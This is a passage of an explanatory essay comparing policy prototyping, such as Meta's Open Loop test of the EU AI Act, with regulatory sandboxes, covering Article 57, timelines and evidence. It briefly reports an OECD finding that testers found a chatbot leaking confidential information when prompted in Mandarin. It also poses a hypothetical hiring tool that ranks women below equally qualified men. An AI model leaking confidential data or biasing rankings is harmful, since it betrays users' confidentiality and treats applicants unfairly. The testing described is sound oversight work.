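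This matters most for documentation. If a few companies had written the documents, the testers could have measured how long it took and seen which sections the companies left blank. An independent reader could then have tried to judge from the documents whether each system complied, which Andrade and Zarra took to be the purpose of Article 11. Without such a test, companies may have misjudged the task, whether they thought it easy or excessive.

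A participant's account gives a similar impression. In *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes*, Fuelle (2023) calls Credo AI's part in the programme "hands-on testing", but then describes the company's advice on how to improve the Act. She observes, for example, that some explanations of a model give people false confidence in its results. The advice is often sensible, but Credo AI could have sent it to the Commission without taking part in the programme.

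The exercise was closer to a well-run consultation than to a trial, and it had some advantages over an ordinary consultation. Everyone received the same questions, so we can see that companies accepted most of the demands on data and objected to two, which is more convincing than a general complaint about burdens. The forum also reached small firms that might not otherwise have been heard, including some that had not read the proposal before. The hospital scenario also had a right answer, although Andrade and Zarra do not report what share of participants gave it.

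Andrade and Zarra caution that the findings may not hold for medium and large firms. A more serious risk is that companies misjudge their own ability to comply, because so many of the study's results are such judgements. A larger sample would not have fixed this. If small companies tend to underestimate the work of documentation, surveying 500 of them would give a more precise estimate with the same bias.

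Companies also received benefits for taking part. Meta invited them to talks and question sessions with its PyTorch and AI research teams, and Open Loop featured them on its website. Some of those chosen for the programme's second phase were also to receive advertising credits on Meta's platforms. Researchers often compensate participants, and there is no sign that any reward depended on particular answers. Still, the Act would regulate Meta, which provided the credits and selected the firms that would continue. An independent body could have paid every participant the same fee, which would have removed doubt about the rewards' influence at little cost.

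### Later uses of the method

Open Loop continued after Andrade left in 2024, but its later programmes have moved away from draft laws. In September 2024 it started a programme in the United Kingdom on competition among AI foundation models, the large general models on which other products build. Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models* describes how British organisations analysed the AI principles that the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, had already issued as guidance, and recommended changes for future versions.

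The Indian programme of July 2025 is closer to the original idea. It looks at how companies can apply India's data protection act and its draft rules, particularly when they anonymise data for generative AI. The act had already passed, but testing could still improve the draft rules before they took effect.

Open Loop held workshops on simplifying the EU's digital laws between June and September 2025. Its *EU Sprint Series* (2025) reports that more than 120 experts met in six European cities to describe and group problems with the AI Act and the data protection rules, and to suggest solutions. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. That may encourage frankness, but it also makes the claims harder to check. The workshops were not policy prototyping like the 2020 test, because participants had no prototype to apply,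 but they may well have produced ideas worth prototyping.

Ooms and co-authors carried out a policy prototyping study independently of Open Loop. It examined human oversight, which was also the subject of the last of the five activities in 2022. The objection about Meta's sponsorship doesn't apply to their study, but an independent study still has to get companies to do more than state their opinions.

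*PolicyPad* (2025) uses "policy prototyping" differently, to mean drafting rules for how a chatbot should behave. The people who write such a rule can try it on the model straight away and revise it if they dislike the answers, which is much harder with a rule for companies.

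## How does policy prototyping differ from a regulatory sandbox?

Policy prototyping tests a draft rule, whereas a regulatory sandbox tests a product. In a sandbox, a public authority lets firms test something new for a limited time under its supervision, usually under existing laws. The two are easy to confuse because both are small, temporary and voluntary.

| | Policy prototype, as Open Loop runs it | Regulatory sandbox |
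|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | A draft rule | A new product |
| Timing | Before lawmakers adopt the rule | Usually after the rule exists, often before the product's general release |
| Organiser | Meta, with public and private partners | A public authority |
| Legal force of the rule | None | Full, apart from any relief the authority grants |
| Risk to real customers | None, if the draft only adds duties | Possible, for a limited number |
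| Gain for firms | Early sight of a rule and a chance to influence it | Guidance, sometimes legal relief, often credibility with investors |
| Lesson for regulators | Where a text is unclear or unworkable | How a product behaves and how existing rules apply to it |

A government could also run a policy prototype, but a company cannot run a regulatory sandbox because it has no power to supervise other firms or excuse them from a rule. For this reason, the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes sandboxes as the most institutionalised form of regulatory experiment.

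### One hiring tool in both tests

Suppose a company has built software that ranks job applications, and lawmakers are considering requiring companies to check such software for bias before selling it. In a policy prototype, the company tries to carry out the check described in the draft rule. It might discover that it can't compare ethnic groups because it never asked applicants about their ethnicity, or that another participant counts something different as bias. The drafters could then define "bias" in the rule. The test doesn't cost any applicant an interview, but it also doesn't show whether the rule would make hiring fairer.

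In a sandbox under the EU AI Act, a company tests its tool without any change to the law. The company and the authority first agree on a plan, which might let the tool rank applications at two employers for three months. If the authority noticed that the tool ranked women below equally qualified men, the company would have to correct this, and the authority could stop the test if the company failed to. The sandbox would then have exposed a fault in the product that studying the law's wording could not reveal, but some applicants might already have missed an interview because of it.

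For example, the OECD reports that testers in the pilot for Singapore's AI testing sandbox found a chatbot that handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when they wrote to it in Mandarin.

### From financial technology to Article 57

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox of the current type in 2016, for firms with new financial technology. Brennen and Perault explain how it works in *Experimenting with experimentation* (2024), an essay for the Brookings Institution. Admitted firms try their products on real consumers while the FCA advises them. The FCA can waive or modify a rule that is too difficult to meet during a test, or promise in a letter not to enforce it, but it cannot waive laws outside its remit. More than 50 other countries have since set up sandboxes for financial technology.

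Waivers are valuable in finance because firms often need a licence before they can serve anyone. The AI Act gives an authority less to waive, since most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and need no prior approval. A sandbox under Article 57 of the Act mainly offers supervised guidance. A provider develops and tests a system under an agreed plan before putting it on the market, and the authority advises on what the law requires. At the end the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence of compliance. Other authorities must take the report into account in the provider's favour, but it isn't conclusive.

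Participants also get some protection from penalties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) explains that authorities may not fine a company for violations during the test if it follows their guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for damage to third parties. This protection is limited because most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems start only when a system goes on the market or into use, after the sandbox stage. It therefore matters mostly for other laws, such as data protection law, and only where the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the test.

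Some sandboxes offer no relief from the law. France's data protection authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because participants must obey the law in full. Colombia's works in a similar way, according to *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2023). Companies there assess the privacy risks of an AI project before designing it, and the regulator advises them on how to reduce those risks. A public authority supervises the work in these schemes, as in the FCA's, but they grant no exemption from the law, so an exemption can't be part of the definition of a sandbox.

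### Where the EU's sandboxes stand

The AI Act originally required each member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had one running and 16 states had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the experience helped its AI agency publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. The Regulatory Review reported that Spain's was still the only one running in May 2026.

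The EU then moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the same package postponed the high-risk rules for employment systems, such as the hiring tool, to 2 December 2027. Under the old timetable, the sandboxes and these rules would have started on the same day. They are now four months apart, which is still very little time to apply, run a test and receive an exit report.

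The detailed rules for running sandboxes also came late. The European Commission published a draft in December 2025, and *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), a paper from October, still cites it as a draft. The Omnibus also creates an EU-level sandbox. According to the law firm CMS, the original proposal was for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to run it from 2028. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the industry group ACT, welcomes another change, which gives companies more room to test high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, in real conditions outside a sandbox. The maker of a hiring tool may therefore have less reason to join one.

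Germany used something like policy prototyping to test how a regulatory sandbox would work. From May 2025, its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and two partners simulated an AI sandbox to find out which procedures would cause trouble in a real one. They published their final report in March 2026, according to the regulator's *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

### What Open Loop's participants wanted

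Open Loop's 2022 test of the AI Act proposal ended with an optional activity on sandboxes. The testers asked companies whether they could imagine joining one and what it would need for them to innovate. Almost all who answered liked the idea, as Andrade and Zarra report. That is unsurprising, since a sandbox offers companies help and asked nothing of them at that stage. Their conditions are more informative:

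- **Collaboration.** Evo wanted participants to share problems and improve their solutions together over time.
- **Transparency.** The regulator and the participants should be open about their intentions.
- **Guidance and legal certainty.** Translated asked for "advance rulings", opinions that would commit the regulator on precisely written questions.
- **Protection from enforcement.** Credo AI wanted companies to be able to raise concerns without the regulator later using them against the company.

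The adopted Act meets some of these wishes by providing guidance and limiting fines, but an exit report gives less certainty than the binding answers Translated had in mind. A company will admit more if the results stay private, but then other companies learn less. Under Article 57, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an exit report may become public only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree.

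Andrade and Zarra also identify a problem that a sandbox could solve better than any redrafting of the proposal. Participants said that some risks, and a system's accuracy, become apparent only in real use, yet the proposal required providers to assess risks before putting a system on the market. A small, supervised trial would let providers observe the system in real use before its market release.

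Open Loop published a separate report on the sandbox provision in April 2023. According to Open Loop's summary of the report, sandboxes need clear goals, technical expertise and transparency to foster innovation and compliance. Expertise was not among the forum's four conditions, but it may be the hardest to provide. The OECD reports that regulators often lack the technical and project management skills to supervise complex AI systems.

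In the same month, Andrade and colleagues published a more critical view with the think tank Demos Helsinki. They argue that sandboxes concentrate too much on compliance and take existing policy "for granted", whereas policy prototyping can address technology and policy together. Andrade and Zarra were comparing their own method with an alternative, so their criticism calls for some caution. It fits Malta's sandbox well, because auditors there examine the technology and not the effects of the rules, but it fits Colombia's less well, because the regulator there also hoped to use the results to recommend changes to the law.

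### Where the line blurs

Sandboxes were helping to produce new rules before they were called sandboxes. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telecommunications firms try out mobile money, for which no rules existed, and five years later it issued guidelines on electronic money. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, now runs a sandbox for medical AI. Its findings go to a national commission that is advising on a new regulatory framework, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025).

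During the negotiations on the AI Act, a proposed amendment in the European Parliament would have had sandboxes facilitate the "testing of possible adaptations of the regulatory framework". Andrade and Zarra welcomed this as consistent with what participants had said. But the amendment listed only two purposes, more innovation and lower compliance costs, whereas one participant, MLcube, had wanted to find out whether rules were too strict or too loose. The adopted Act has the broader and vaguer aim of "evidence-based regulatory learning". The legal scholar Longo accordingly sees the EU's AI sandboxes as a way to examine legal norms in order to develop them further.

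Brennen and Perault would combine a sandbox, which tests a new product under relaxed rules, with a policy experiment, which tests a new policy for a limited time in a controlled setting. Policy experiments go further than Open Loop's prototypes because people live with the policy. In Los Angeles, for instance, 3,200 residents received $1,000 a month for a year in a test of basic income. The proposed "policy product trial" would test new products and new rules at once. A government would run it for a short, fixed period and suspend existing rules where necessary, and companies would have to share their data. Brennen and Perault propose such a trial for generative AI.

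For the hiring tool, this could mean trying a new version on real applicants together with a new duty to tell rejected candidates the main reason. Regulators would see how the company interpreted the duty and how applicants fared. But if complaints fell, they couldn't tell whether the new version or the new duty was responsible. Separating the two would take at least four groups, with each version, old and new, used with and without the duty. Finding enough companies could be difficult, since sandboxes in the United States have attracted few participants.

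### The evidence on sandboxes

Sandboxes have a longer record than policy prototyping, but most of the evidence concerns the firms that took part. The best-known study, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, examined the FCA's scheme. Brennen and Perault report that firms that entered it raised 15% more capital over the following two years, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Supervision may have reassured investors that these firms met their legal obligations.

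In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a critical review of their first decade, Allen (2025) points out that the economists did not rule out another explanation: admission acts as a stamp of approval. In that case, some of the money might otherwise have gone to equally good firms outside the scheme. She also objects that figures on funding and patents do not show whether customers benefited or regulation improved. The economists cautioned that their results do not show that sandboxes are good for society overall.

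Allen collects less favourable evidence on those wider questions:

- A 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance and a Cambridge research centre found that regulators could resolve most questions from sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.
- An international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for tests across borders. Nine passed the assessment, and two firms reached live testing.
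- The law professor Douglas Sarro found that Canadian regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee crypto trading platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. They tended to act on risks only when these resembled familiar ones or had already caused serious harm.

Sarro's finding is the most damaging, because early learning about new risks is a large part of what sandboxes are meant to provide. Still, much of Allen's case concerns schemes that suspend consumer protections, which the EU's AI sandboxes do much less. Her examples of generative AI's failures, such as a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry", are also out of date. Neither objection affects her doubts about what regulators learn.

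### Shared and separate weaknesses

Most of those doubts apply to policy prototyping too. Both methods rely on volunteers. Allen notes that regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or about firms that insist the law doesn't apply to them. Open Loop's tests probably missed many such firms too. In both methods, regulators also get much of their information through companies and may gradually adopt the companies' view of the problem. Allen thinks this danger is greater in a sandbox, where the regulator has chosen a firm and wants it to succeed. In Open Loop's case, a company helped choose the question.

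Neither method ensures that anyone uses the results. The OECD finds that even South Korea, which has much experience with regulatory experiments, struggles to turn sandbox results into better rules. Open Loop has not shown that its tests changed the AI Act.

Sandboxes are mainly where outsiders are put at risk and where firms might seek out the most lenient authority, a concern Marcelin raises about the EU's national schemes. A company testing a prototype law without legal force has no reason to seek a lenient authority, because the law doesn't bind it.

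But that lack of force is also the main weakness specific to policy prototyping, because nobody holds companies to what they say they would do. In a sandbox, the authority can watch the hiring tool rank real applicants and compare the results with the company's predictions. It can do this only under existing rules, perhaps with some relaxed, whereas a policy prototype can also test a stricter rule that no parliament has yet passed.
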